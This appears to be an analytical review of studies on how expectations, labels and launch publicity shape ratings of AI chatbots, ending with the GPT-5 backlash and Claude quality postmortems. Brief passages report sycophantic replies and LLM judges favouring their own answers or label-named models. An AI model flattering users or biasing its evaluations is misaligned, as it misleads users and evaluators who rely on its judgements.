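The gain was 7 milliseconds, compared with 23 milliseconds from practice between the first and second halves. The gain is also uncertain. It was reported as 0.12 standard deviations, based on how much the effect varied between people. With the 58 people in this part of the analysis, a simple test on each person's averages would give t = 0.12 × √58 = 0.9. Chance alone would produce a value at least that far from zero in more than a third of experiments. The published analysis found stronger evidence because it used about 22,500 individual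 responses and assumed that the sham affected everyone equally. The gain was also no larger among people who had believed in the AI than among those who had not, which is odd if belief caused it.

Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. In one round, the researchers said that AI was smoothing the pointer's movements. In another, they said it was also responding to a sensor under the student's left hand. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students' expected performance averaged 3.6 for the plain mouse and 5.6 for each "AI" version. The experiment found no gain in throughput, which combines speed and accuracy by dividing the difficulty of each movement by the time it took.

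| Task | People | Result without AI | Result with sham AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles, separate groups | 255 | 70.6% solved | 71.1% (errors), 67.6% (webcam) |
| Word puzzles, same people | 75 | 60.8% solved | 61.2% |
| Recognising letters | 58 | 89.4% correct, 611 ms | 90.1% correct, 604 ms |
| Clicking on targets | 28 | 5.54 bits per second | 5.57 (smoothing), 5.60 (sensor) |

None of these experiments shows a large effect on performance, but a small effect is harder to rule out. The mouse study had 28 participants, and a study with a similar design would need about 545 to reliably detect an effect of 0.12 standard deviations.

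The mouse study also found no significant differences in how hard or how usable the students found each version. Kosch and colleagues' participants still believed after the puzzles that the AI had helped, but they were asked to compare their performance with and without AI. On a standard workload questionnaire, which asks about one condition at a time, their ratings did not differ significantly either. Von Felten and colleagues asked for a comparison only before the task, and afterwards used questionnaires about one condition at a time. In interviews, however, students described the mouse with smoothing as faster and smoother, and none suspected a trick.

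The wording of a question may therefore affect how much people's prior beliefs about a system influence their answers after they have used it. Participants in the letter task still thought they had scored higher with the AI, yet they were neutral about the statement that it had improved their performance. Prior beliefs may have more influence on answers about which of two systems was better than on answers about how tiring the work was. If so, this is a problem for ratings of named models, because people usually collect them to compare products.

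### The caring or manipulative chatbot

Word puzzles and mouse clicks leave little scope for the second route because a sham, unlike a chatbot, can't respond to what the user does. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues asked 310 people to try a chatbot for mental health support and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, the researchers told a randomly chosen third that the chatbot cared about its users, a third that it had no motives, and a third that it was manipulative. About half of each group talked to GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest talked to ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

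The table shows how far people agreed with statements about the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Told it was caring | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 is trustworthy | 5.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| GPT-3 is empathetic | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| GPT-3 gave effective mental health advice | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| I would recommend GPT-3 to a friend | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
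| ELIZA is trustworthy | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| ELIZA gave effective mental health advice | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

One sentence about GPT-3's motives raised its rating for advice by almost a point, although the sentence contained no information about the quality of the advice. The warning lowered trust but barely changed the ratings for advice or recommendation. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of people told the chatbot was caring believed it, but fewer than half of those told it was manipulative did. A negative description also had little effect in the letter task.

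Praise did not raise ELIZA's ratings, even though they were close to the bottom of the scale and had room to rise. Most people found that it repeated itself and talked nonsense, and assimilation apparently needs a product that is at least plausible. There may even have been a slight contrast effect. People who had heard that ELIZA was caring reported the most frustration (14.4 on a scale from 1 to 20), and those who had heard that it was manipulative reported the least (11.4). But this was one of about twenty questions, so the difference could be due to chance.

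### How belief can change the conversation

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also argue that belief and behaviour reinforce each other. Because a language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, a user who thinks the chatbot cares may write warmly and confide more, get a reply in a similar tone, and take it as proof that the chatbot cares. A suspicious user may write curtly, get a cooler reply and grow more suspicious. Two people can then rate the same chatbot differently, with each rating accurately describing that person's conversation. Hiding the chatbot's reputation from people who later read the transcripts would not remove this effect, because the users' beliefs have already changed the text.

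The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers used two programs to score how positive each message was, and checked whether the scores rose or fell during a conversation. Among people who thought GPT-3 was manipulative, both the users' messages and the replies grew more negative. The averages and conversation lengths in the study's supplement imply that this group had only 16 members. The statistical test treated their hundreds of messages as independent, which makes the trend look more certain than it is.

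In Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*, Pataranutaporn describes a matching upward spiral among people who thought the chatbot was caring. The supplement offers little support for this. GPT-3's replies to those people became very slightly more positive by one program's scores but showed no significant increase by the other's, and the users' own messages showed no upward trend by either. These users may have written warmly from the start, but a spiral would require their messages to grow warmer.

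Another problem is that these trends group people by the motive they perceived, not the one the researchers assigned. The conversation may cause the belief, since someone who gets cold or useless replies may conclude that the chatbot is manipulative. This seems to matter, because people who thought GPT-3 was caring rated its advice 2.6 points higher than people who thought it was manipulative, while the difference between the randomly assigned groups was 0.9 points. Only the 0.9-point difference can safely count as an effect of what the researchers said.

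### From sham AI to real products

None of these studies closely matches the situation of a person rating the latest chatbot. The sham systems gave no answers to judge, and the chatbots were far weaker than today's. Most of the beliefs were about AI in general or a chatbot's motives, whereas launch hype is about a particular model's capability. The sessions were also short. In both word-puzzle experiments, people's estimates of their own performance were much lower after the task than before it, with or without the AI, and nobody followed them long enough to see whether the AI's remaining advantage would disappear.

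Effects of this kind don't always replicate. In 2018, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, even if they did nothing. Von Felten and colleagues cite a 2025 study involving three of the same researchers among those that found no such effect. Its title describes the placebo effect of these settings as "not always strong".

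*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), a study of energy labels, comes closer to how people choose a model. British employees chose between two versions of a fictional chatbot, one labelled with five stars for performance and the other with three, though both were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. When only the stars were visible, 4.7% chose the three-star version. When labels also showed that this version used less energy, 39% chose it, so both groups were large enough to compare their ratings.

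Those who had picked five stars reported higher satisfaction (a median of 6.0 versus 5.3) and higher quality (5.3 versus 5.0). The two groups wrote a similar number of prompts of similar length, so there was no sign that they had used the chatbot differently, though the study could have missed a small difference.

Assimilation would produce this gap in ratings, but people had chosen their own version. Those who passed up the energy-saving option may already have been more enthusiastic about AI, or may have wanted to feel that they had chosen well. An experiment that swaps the models' names, such as *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), can avoid this problem because the researchers decide which model each person believes they are using.

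## Experiments that give the same output different labels

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (July 2026), Robert Morabito and colleagues had people use one model, often labeled with another model's name.

The study had 162 participants in the United States. Each person used one of six models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5, or Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4. Before starting, everyone read a page introducing a model from the same company. The page gave the model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, and compared it with the other models in its family. A third of the participants read about the model they were about to use (the matched group), a third about a stronger one (the oversold group), and a third about a weaker one (the undersold group).

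Everyone then did three tasks with the chatbot, in the same order. They tried to recreate a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and turned sets of letters into funny phrases, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. The best entry in each task won $10. People rated the chatbot's usefulness and ease of use, and separately its intelligence, before the first task and after the last. GPT-5 scored the finished work.

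The page changed people's opinions before they had typed anything.

| Rating before use | Oversold | Matched | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Intelligence (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |

The oversold and undersold groups' ratings differed by 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence. Frequent chatbot users were not significantly less affected than others.

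These gaps understate the effect of the page, because a third of each group read about the middle model. The rest of the oversold group read about the best model, and the rest of the undersold group read about the weakest. The effect of reading about the best model rather than the weakest should therefore be one and a half times the gap between the groups, or about one point on the intelligence scale.

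Given the experiment's design, only chance can explain why underselling a model appears in the table to lower its perceived intelligence more than overselling raises it. Participants gave these ratings before using a model, so the ratings could depend only on the page they had read. Together, the oversold and undersold groups read the same pages in the same proportions as the matched group. Without chance variation, the matched average would therefore be exactly halfway between the other two, at about 5.1, and the observed 5.3 is within the margin of error.

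### Did the gap survive?

After the three tasks, the undersold group's ratings had risen, the oversold group's had fallen, and the matched group's had fallen slightly. Morabito and colleagues say the gap between the groups narrowed but did not fully close. This is the main support for their title, but they report no test of it. Their table of group averages and tests of differences between groups cover only the ratings before use. A chart shows each group's average change, and the appendix gives the final ratings only for all groups combined.

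The study may have been too small for such a test. With 54 people in each group, a gap has to be at least about 0.38 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The gap in usefulness started at 0.43, so it would have stopped being significant after shrinking by only 11%. The gap in intelligence would have had to shrink by about 42%.

Comparing the final ratings directly would also be misleading, because the groups had used different models. To oversell a model, the page had to describe a better one, so 36 of the 54 people in the oversold group used the weakest model in a family and none used the best. In the undersold group, 36 used the best and none used the weakest. If the oversold group still gave higher ratings at the end despite their worse chatbots, the page must have had a strong influence. If the ratings had converged, the page might have lost its influence, or the undersold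 group's better models might have made up for it.

The fair comparison is between people who used the same model. Each model had 27 users, nine for each description, so one could analyze how the final ratings depended on the real model and on the description.

Morabito and colleagues also compared changes in ratings among people with equally strong models. Those who had read the most flattering descriptions lowered their ratings most. This shows that people revised their opinions, but it doesn't show that the descriptions still influenced them. If that influence had vanished completely, the ratings that started highest would also have fallen most.

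If the gap did last, it would not contradict expectation-disconfirmation theory, as Morabito and colleagues suggest. In Oliver's version, expectations affect satisfaction directly as well as through disappointment or pleasant surprise.

### How people worked and what they produced

On the letters task, the oversold group sent more messages than the others, and their messages were shorter and closer together. The undersold group wrote fewer, longer messages that more often built on the chatbot's last suggestion. The oversold group also copied more of the chatbot's wording. On a similarity scale where 1 means a word-for-word copy, their final phrases averaged 0.32, compared with 0.17 in the undersold group and 0.15 in the matched group.

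Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to the page, but the comparison has the same flaw as the final ratings. Most of the oversold group used GPT-3.5 or Claude 3 Haiku, and someone whose chatbot keeps producing unfunny phrases may send one short request after another, whatever they have read about it. The published comparisons of behaviour don't adjust for the real model, so either the page or the model could explain the differences.

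The pattern was also much weaker on the other two tasks. The letters task was the most open-ended, which might have given expectations more room to have an effect, but everyone did it last, so the effect might instead have grown with time. Morabito and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations because the task order was fixed. They also measured 17 kinds of behaviour on each task without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the 51 results would look significant by chance.

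Their analysis of the finished work does account for both the page and the real model. Each step up to a stronger model raised the quality score by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step from undersold to matched to oversold raised it by 0.14, which was not statistically significant. As in the experiments with sham AI, changing what people believed had no clear effect on how well they did.

That result doesn't rule out an effect. The reported figures imply a margin of error from about −0.11 to 0.38 for the page, so a flattering description could have improved the work almost as much as a better model did, or made it slightly worse.

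The quality scores also have a problem. Three more people scored 54 entries from each task to check them. The table shows how closely the scores agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column, calculated from the first, estimates how closely a fourth person's scores would agree with the average of the three.

| Task | One person with another | GPT-5 with the average of three people | A fourth person with that average (estimate) |
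|---|---|---|---|
| Recreating a picture | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Job application message | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Phrases from letters | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Morabito and colleagues compared GPT-5 with the average of three people. Across the tasks, GPT-5's mean agreement with that average was 0.30, the same as people's agreement with each other, and they take this as evidence that GPT-5 was about as good a judge as a person. But the comparison favors GPT-5, because individual quirks partly cancel out in an average, making it easier to agree with than one person. On the message and letters tasks, GPT-5 agreed with the average only about half as well as another person would have.

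Those were also the only two tasks on which stronger models scored significantly higher. On the picture task, DALL-E 3 drew every picture, so the chatbots could differ only in how they worded the request. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 probably did help people write better messages than GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did. But the evidence in this study depends on GPT-5's judgments, which only partly matched people's, and GPT-5 was judging some of its own work.

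### What changes in opinion depended on

Morabito and colleagues then tested which of three factors predicted how much each person's rating of the chatbot changed between the start and the end. The table gives the change in rating, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each factor.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
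| Quality of the finished work, scored by GPT-5 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Rise in the person's confidence in doing the tasks with the chatbot | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| How well the chatbot met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The two figures for quality are not significantly different from zero, but the other four clearly are. Morabito and colleagues conclude from this that users' ratings, including the votes behind public leaderboards, "measure expectation management at least as much as the model itself".

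These regressions predict the change in a rating, but the conclusion is about its level. Suppose users start with the rating the page suggests and end with the rating their chatbot deserves, 6 for a strong one and 4 for a weak one. A user who expects a strong chatbot and gets one starts and ends at 6, while a user who expects a weak one and gets one starts and ends at 4. Neither rating changes, although one user had a much better chatbot. These users' final ratings depend only on the chatbot, but the change in their ratings also depends on the page.

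Even if the participants had been perfectly fair users of this kind, the change in their ratings would have had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the quality of their work. This is because half of the variation in the change would come from the page, and the real model accounted for only about 7% of the variation in quality scores. The observed correlations, in the first row of the table, have margins of error of about 0.15 either way. The range for intelligence (0.11) includes 0.2, and the range for usefulness (−0.01) ends a little below it. Real people's ratings also contain noise, which would lower the expected correlation further, so the lack of a clear link is weak evidence about whether people noticed quality.

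The link with expectations is close to true by definition, because someone who thinks more highly of a chatbot after using it than before has found it better than expected. Morabito and colleagues reply that people answered the questions on different scales and at different times, so the link is "informative rather than mechanical". Different scales make it less likely that people repeated an answer, but both answers could still reflect the same surprise.

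Confidence is a more independent measure because the questions were about the user, not the chatbot. But one of the statements people rated was that they believed they had succeeded at the task using the chatbot. A user who was pleased with the result would agree with that and also think better of the chatbot. The link may therefore show that people rate a model by how good its work seems to them, as most people assume they do. How good the work seemed was only loosely related to GPT-5's score for it, with a correlation of 0.21 between the rise in confidence and the score.

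The study doesn't report how much the final ratings varied with the page or how much they varied with the real model, so it doesn't support the words "at least as much". It does show that a page of text can change how people rate a chatbot they haven't used. The difference in perceived intelligence (p = 0.0009) would easily meet the stricter threshold that corrects for testing two scales, but the difference in usefulness (p = 0.029) would narrowly miss it.

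### Why the result does not carry over to blind votes

Each participant in this study used one chatbot for a session, under a name they had just read about, and rated it on its own. Arena voters compare two models whose names are hidden, which largely keeps such beliefs out of the vote. The study's results therefore apply much more directly to app ratings, satisfaction surveys and staff feedback on a newly introduced workplace tool than to Arena. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding a model's identity or measuring users' expectations whenever an evaluation relies on users' judgement, though they say it is an open question how much hiding achieves.

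The study does show that leaderboards can influence ratings. The reasoning and creativity scores on the introductory page came from the models' positions in Arena's rankings, so a model's success in earlier votes was part of what raised people's opinion of it. A manager who sees that a model ranks high on Arena, and then hears from staff that it is excellent, may count this as two pieces of evidence even though the staff had seen the ranking too.

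### Other experiments on expectations

Morabito and colleagues cite two other 2026 papers to support the idea that ratings mix a product's reputation with its performance, and one of them, *From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026), supports it well. Its two experiments, with a total sample of 1,260, used short statements to raise or lower expectations before people and language models evaluated suggestions. People and models both rated suggestions of equal quality higher when expectations were higher. The distortion grew with the gap between expectation and actual quality, as it would under assimilation. The experiments showed no sign of the backlash that some theories predict when a product falls far short of expectations.

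*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label indicating how trustworthy the AI was. Better labels increased people's trust in a product, their willingness to use it and how much money they thought it was worth, but did not improve their opinion of the brand. Participants responded to products without a label much as they did to those with a middling one.

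The products did not exist and nobody could use them, so this experiment can't show what happens when reputation and performance conflict. It corresponds to the ratings that Morabito and colleagues collected before the first task. The participants were not wrong to rely on the trustworthiness label, because such a label is supposed to carry information and someone who knows nothing else about a fridge has good reason to use it.

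A third study they cite, by Bangerl and colleagues (2025), suggests that beliefs about AI can affect the work itself. According to *CreAltive Collaboration?*, OwnYourAI's summary of the study, people used ChatGPT-4 in a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. They misjudged how creative ChatGPT was and relied more on their own ideas, which reduced their fluency (usually measured as the number of ideas a person produces).

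The two studies may be compatible. Morabito and colleagues point out that when a person decides whether to accept an AI's advice, too little trust leads directly to worse results. In their tasks, the chatbot wrote most of the material regardless of how people felt about it, so trust had less chance to affect the outcome. If that explanation is right, expectations should affect results more when the user can easily ignore the AI.

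### Stories with a human or an AI label

A simpler way to isolate the effect of belief is to keep a text the same and change only its stated author. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University did this in a study released as a preprint, *Bot or not*, and later published in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. The preprint's main experiment had 1,498 readers. Several news outlets reported in August 2026 that the study had 1,682.

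Each participant read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports. The researchers told each participant, sometimes falsely, that the author was a person or an AI. Readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). But they rated any story higher if they thought a person had written it. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the highest ratings went to ChatGPT's stories that were falsely labeled as human.

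The label's effect is the better supported of these findings, because the same stories appeared with both labels. The finding that readers preferred ChatGPT's stories is based on three stories of each kind, and a different six might have given the opposite result.

*ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments in which readers had to guess who had written the stories. A group of 424 people guessed right 40% of the time, and a group of 481 did so 52% of the time. The first figure is below chance, which suggests that those readers noticed a difference between the stories but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The second group's guesses were no different from chance. Readers who can't identify the author from the text have to rely on the label, so a false label influences them as much as a true one.

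*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) tested how much a label changes a choice between two texts, which is closer to an Arena vote. The experiment used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one story about a bus journey in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of 30 of them. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose whether Queneau's or GPT-4's passage fitted each style better. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

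| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's passage | Language models' choices of GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's versions. That preference disappeared when the labels were correct and grew when they were swapped. On average, the labels shifted people's choices by about 0.28 in log-odds, the unit of the Bradley–Terry model, or 48 Elo points. That is larger than the shift of 0.2 in the invented example where voters could see the names.

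The figure does not apply directly to chatbots. The difference between a person and a machine probably means more to readers of literature than the difference between two AI companies. The human label also named Queneau, so his fame may explain some of the effect. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias in the language models when they changed the labels to "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but they did not repeat that test with people.

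The effect of an AI label also depends on the kind of writing. In experiments with 325 and 489 people, Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found that readers became less absorbed in contemporary fiction when they thought an AI had written it. The label made no difference for science fiction, possibly because readers thought an AI was a more suitable author for it.

*Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories*, a summary of another experiment, reports that people rated a story lower when they knew an AI had written it, but spent as much time and money on it as people who believed the author was human. If labels affect ratings more than they affect behaviour, how long people keep using a model may be better evidence of its value to them than their ratings.

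The word "AI" lowered people's ratings in these experiments but raised expectations in the experiments with sham AI. People seem to expect AI to be good at helping with a task and bad at writing a moving story.

### Labels and LLM judges

Language models have learned from a lot of text containing opinions about AI and AI companies. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, the difference between correct and swapped labels was 34 percentage points for language models and 14 for people. In a second experiment, where 14 models judged stories by all 14, the difference was 26 points. The models marked down writing labeled as AI-generated, whichever AI had produced it.

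In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues found a bias in the same direction for trust. Both people and LLM judges trusted information more when it was labelled as human than when the same information was labelled as AI. Eye-tracking showed that people relied heavily on the label when making their judgments.

Studies disagree about the effect of labeling text with the names of particular models. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write ten blog posts and then judge all 30 with no names, the correct names or false names. Claude chose its own post as the best 47% of the time without names, 60% when the posts carried their real names, and 18% when its posts carried the name Gemini. Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time without names and 11% with them.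 All three judges were generally more likely to choose a post when it was labeled Claude and less likely when it was labeled Gemini.

The names changed scores for specific qualities, such as coherence, by at most 12 percentage points, compared with up to 50 for the choice of a best post. Part of that difference arises because a tiny change in scores can reverse the order of two posts that are almost equally good. The study used only ten topics and three judges, so the exact figures may not hold for other texts.

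*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and far more data, and found that names had almost no effect. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers. Self-preference was the difference between a model's ranking of its own answer and the other seven models' average ranking of that answer. For example, if the others ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it second, the self-preference was two places.

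With the names hidden, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 places too high by this measure. On a subset of 200 questions, the figure was 1.24 with the names hidden and 1.15 with the names showing, so hiding the names did not reduce the bias. Ansari and colleagues think the models respond to familiar features of their own answers, such as style or formatting. The same bias could also have affected the scores GPT-5 gave in Morabito and colleagues' study, where it judged work that people had produced with GPT-5.

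The two results conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. Suppose the name Claude Opus 5 impressed every judge equally and moved its answers up one place in all eight rankings. The rank it gave itself and the average rank the other judges gave it would both improve by one place, so the difference between them, which is the measure of self-preference, would not change. Yet this is the kind of effect that Saraf and colleagues found. To detect it, researchers would have to compare each model's average rank with and without its name, which the rankings on those 200 questions make possible.

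Earlier scores, as well as names, can influence an LLM judge. Kapetanovic and colleagues, in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), ran 192,000 evaluations and found that a judge moved its rating towards an earlier score if that score appeared in its background information. Seeing a model's leaderboard score might influence a judge in the same way, even if the model's name is hidden.

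## Reactions to new models at launch

Labelling experiments change what people believe while keeping the output the same. A product launch changes both, and often the app as well, so it can be hard to tell what people are reacting to, even when thousands of them agree that a new model is worse.

### GPT-5 in August 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to "a legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything".

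According to VentureBeat, GPT-5 scored 94.6% on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 71% for GPT-4o, and 74.9% on a benchmark of real coding tasks, compared with 30.8%. But OpenAI ran its evaluations at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a user might experience. In ChatGPT, a router sent each prompt to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, so many people judged GPT-5 by answers from a weaker setting than the one used in the evaluations.

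GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, o3 and three other models as the default in ChatGPT. OpenAI had designed it to be less effusive than GPT-4o and to use fewer emoji. It had also cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% in tests meant to provoke them. OpenAI acknowledged in the launch post that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction.

Complaints began within hours. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) sorted posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum from 7 to 14 August and found at least one of three common complaints in 1,332 of them (27.2%). Frustration with a version of the product appeared in 598 posts, anger at losing GPT-4o or control in 552, and missing conversations in 370, with some posts containing more than one. Of the 1,332 posts, 734 (55%) were about lost access or lost conversations and were not labelled as frustration with a version.

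ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, so there was roughly one such post for every 500,000 users. The posts show what upset the people who wrote them, but not how many users were upset.

### Possible causes of the complaints

Several things could have caused the reaction, and they have different implications for capability.

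| Possible cause | Did the answers get worse? | Would a blind comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The launch promised too much | No | No |
| GPT-5 had a cooler tone | Yes, for people who liked the old tone | Yes |
| People were attached to GPT-4o | No | Only if they recognised its style |
| The router failed on the first day | Yes, for part of that day | Not if the test bypassed the router |
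| People could no longer choose a model | Yes, where another model suited the task better | No |

The router failure is the best documented. Altman wrote on 8 August that the automatic switching had failed for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (reproduced in Willison, 2025). OpenAI also adjusted how the router chose between models. Someone who tried GPT-5 on launch day and called it weak may have described its answers correctly, but those answers were weak evidence of what GPT-5 could do once the router worked.

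A fault lasting part of a day can't directly explain complaints made weeks later, though a bad first impression might last. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compared what Reddit users wrote about before and after several releases. For GPT-5, the changes in roughly the first nine days correlated at 0.78 with the changes over the full period, which was about five times as long. This suggests the subjects of discussion stayed fairly stable, but the full period includes those nine days, so some of the correlation is automatic.

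Many of the people who complained were emotionally attached to ChatGPT. At least 406 of the 1,332 Reddit complaints (30.5%) involved emotional engagement with it, while an earlier estimate put such engagement at 1.8% of all usage. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of a personal bond in 402 of 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter", objecting to the product without disputing the new model's capability.

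Other people in the campaign depended on GPT-4o for work and had built prompts and procedures around its quirks. A more capable model can do worse with instructions that someone has spent months tuning for its predecessor, so these users may have seen a real drop in their results. That drop would be almost no evidence of how well the new model would work for a new customer.

Users also called GPT-4o's successors cold and soulless. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, disputes this in its title. It also describes the campaign as a grief reaction, which fits some of the posts better than others because many people wrote about their work.

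Disappointed expectations are the hardest cause to isolate. A user who expected an expert in everything could rate a good answer lower because it fell short of that expectation, but nobody randomly assigned users to hear either Altman's promise or a modest one. OpenAI also influenced how people saw the old model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

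On 8 August Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when, according to the company, 0.1% of users still chose it each day. In a user base of 700 million, that share would be 700,000 people. If the figure counts all users, it may understate support for the campaign to keep GPT-4o, because many users had no subscription and so may not have had the option to choose it.

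### Blind comparisons of GPT-5 and GPT-4o

Two comparisons hid the models' names. For one of them, an anonymous developer built a website that showed visitors pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each model, over 5, 10 or 20 rounds, and then told them which model they had favoured. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of those who posted their results on social media preferred GPT-5.

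Nobody published a full count, and people chose whether to take the test and whether to post the result. Suppose half of visitors preferred each model, but 6% of those who preferred GPT-5 posted their result, perhaps because it surprised them, compared with 5% of those who preferred GPT-4o. GPT-5 would win 55% of the posted results. The site also gave each visitor an overall winner, which exaggerates small preferences. If every visitor had a 52% chance of picking GPT-5 in each round, it would be the overall winner for about 54% of people who played five rounds.

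In a more careful test, Surge AI paid 490 evaluators to hold 850 conversations, in which they wrote a prompt, read an answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-5, and said which they preferred. They chose GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. Surge funded the study itself. It sells human evaluations and training data to AI laboratories, so it benefits when people conclude that benchmarks miss something human raters can find, but it had no obvious reason to favour either model.

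The test was blind in that evaluators saw only "Model A" and "Model B", and Surge randomised the labels for each conversation. But GPT-4o used more emoji and a more casual tone, so evaluators who knew it well could have guessed which model was which. The voting site's developer had found the models too easy to tell apart and instructed both to write short answers without formatting.

Surge calls the result "a clear preference" for GPT-4o, which is too strong. Excluding ties, GPT-4o won 52.7% of about 774 choices, equivalent to a lead of 19 Elo points. If evaluators had no preference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The evidence is slightly weaker still because many evaluators judged more than one conversation.

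The two results could differ by chance, but there are also good reasons for them to differ. Surge asked for personal topics, such as venting and sensitive life advice, and excluded science and advanced reasoning, while the website included technical problems. The website's instruction to write briefly and plainly removed much of what people liked about GPT-4o. Surge's evaluators wrote their own prompts and could judge whether an answer suited their situation, while the website's visitors read answers to prompts the site supplied.

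Neither test measured most of what OpenAI had promised. The website used GPT-5 without its reasoning mode, Surge used the chat version, and neither checked the accuracy of answers in a way that could confirm or refute the benchmark gains. When people read ordinary chat answers without knowing which model wrote them, their preferences were close. For comparison, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it reported that human testers preferred it to GPT-4o on 57% to 63% of queries, though companies choose which preference results to publish.

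Besides users' expectations, the blind tests removed the effects of the router, the loss of other models and each user's history with GPT-4o, so the gap between the angry posts and the near-even blind results should not be treated as the size of the expectation effect.

### Complaints that turned out to be right

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to report that its answers had got worse. Anthropic at first found these reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September, traced them to three faults in the systems that run the models.

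The longest-lasting fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests from 5 August. After a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes excluded the most probable next token because of an error in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips.

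Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A small fault is also hard to detect from a test score. Suppose a model normally solves 80% of 500 test problems, and every misrouted request fails. Misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the score by about 0.6 percentage points, while chance typically moves it by about 1.8 points. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. A few people could therefore get one bad answer after another while the average barely changed. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

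It happened again in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes between March and April:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten waits. Its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at that setting.
- On 26 March a faulty update began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.
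- On 16 April a new instruction limited the length of Claude's messages. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline, as habituation would. At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems.

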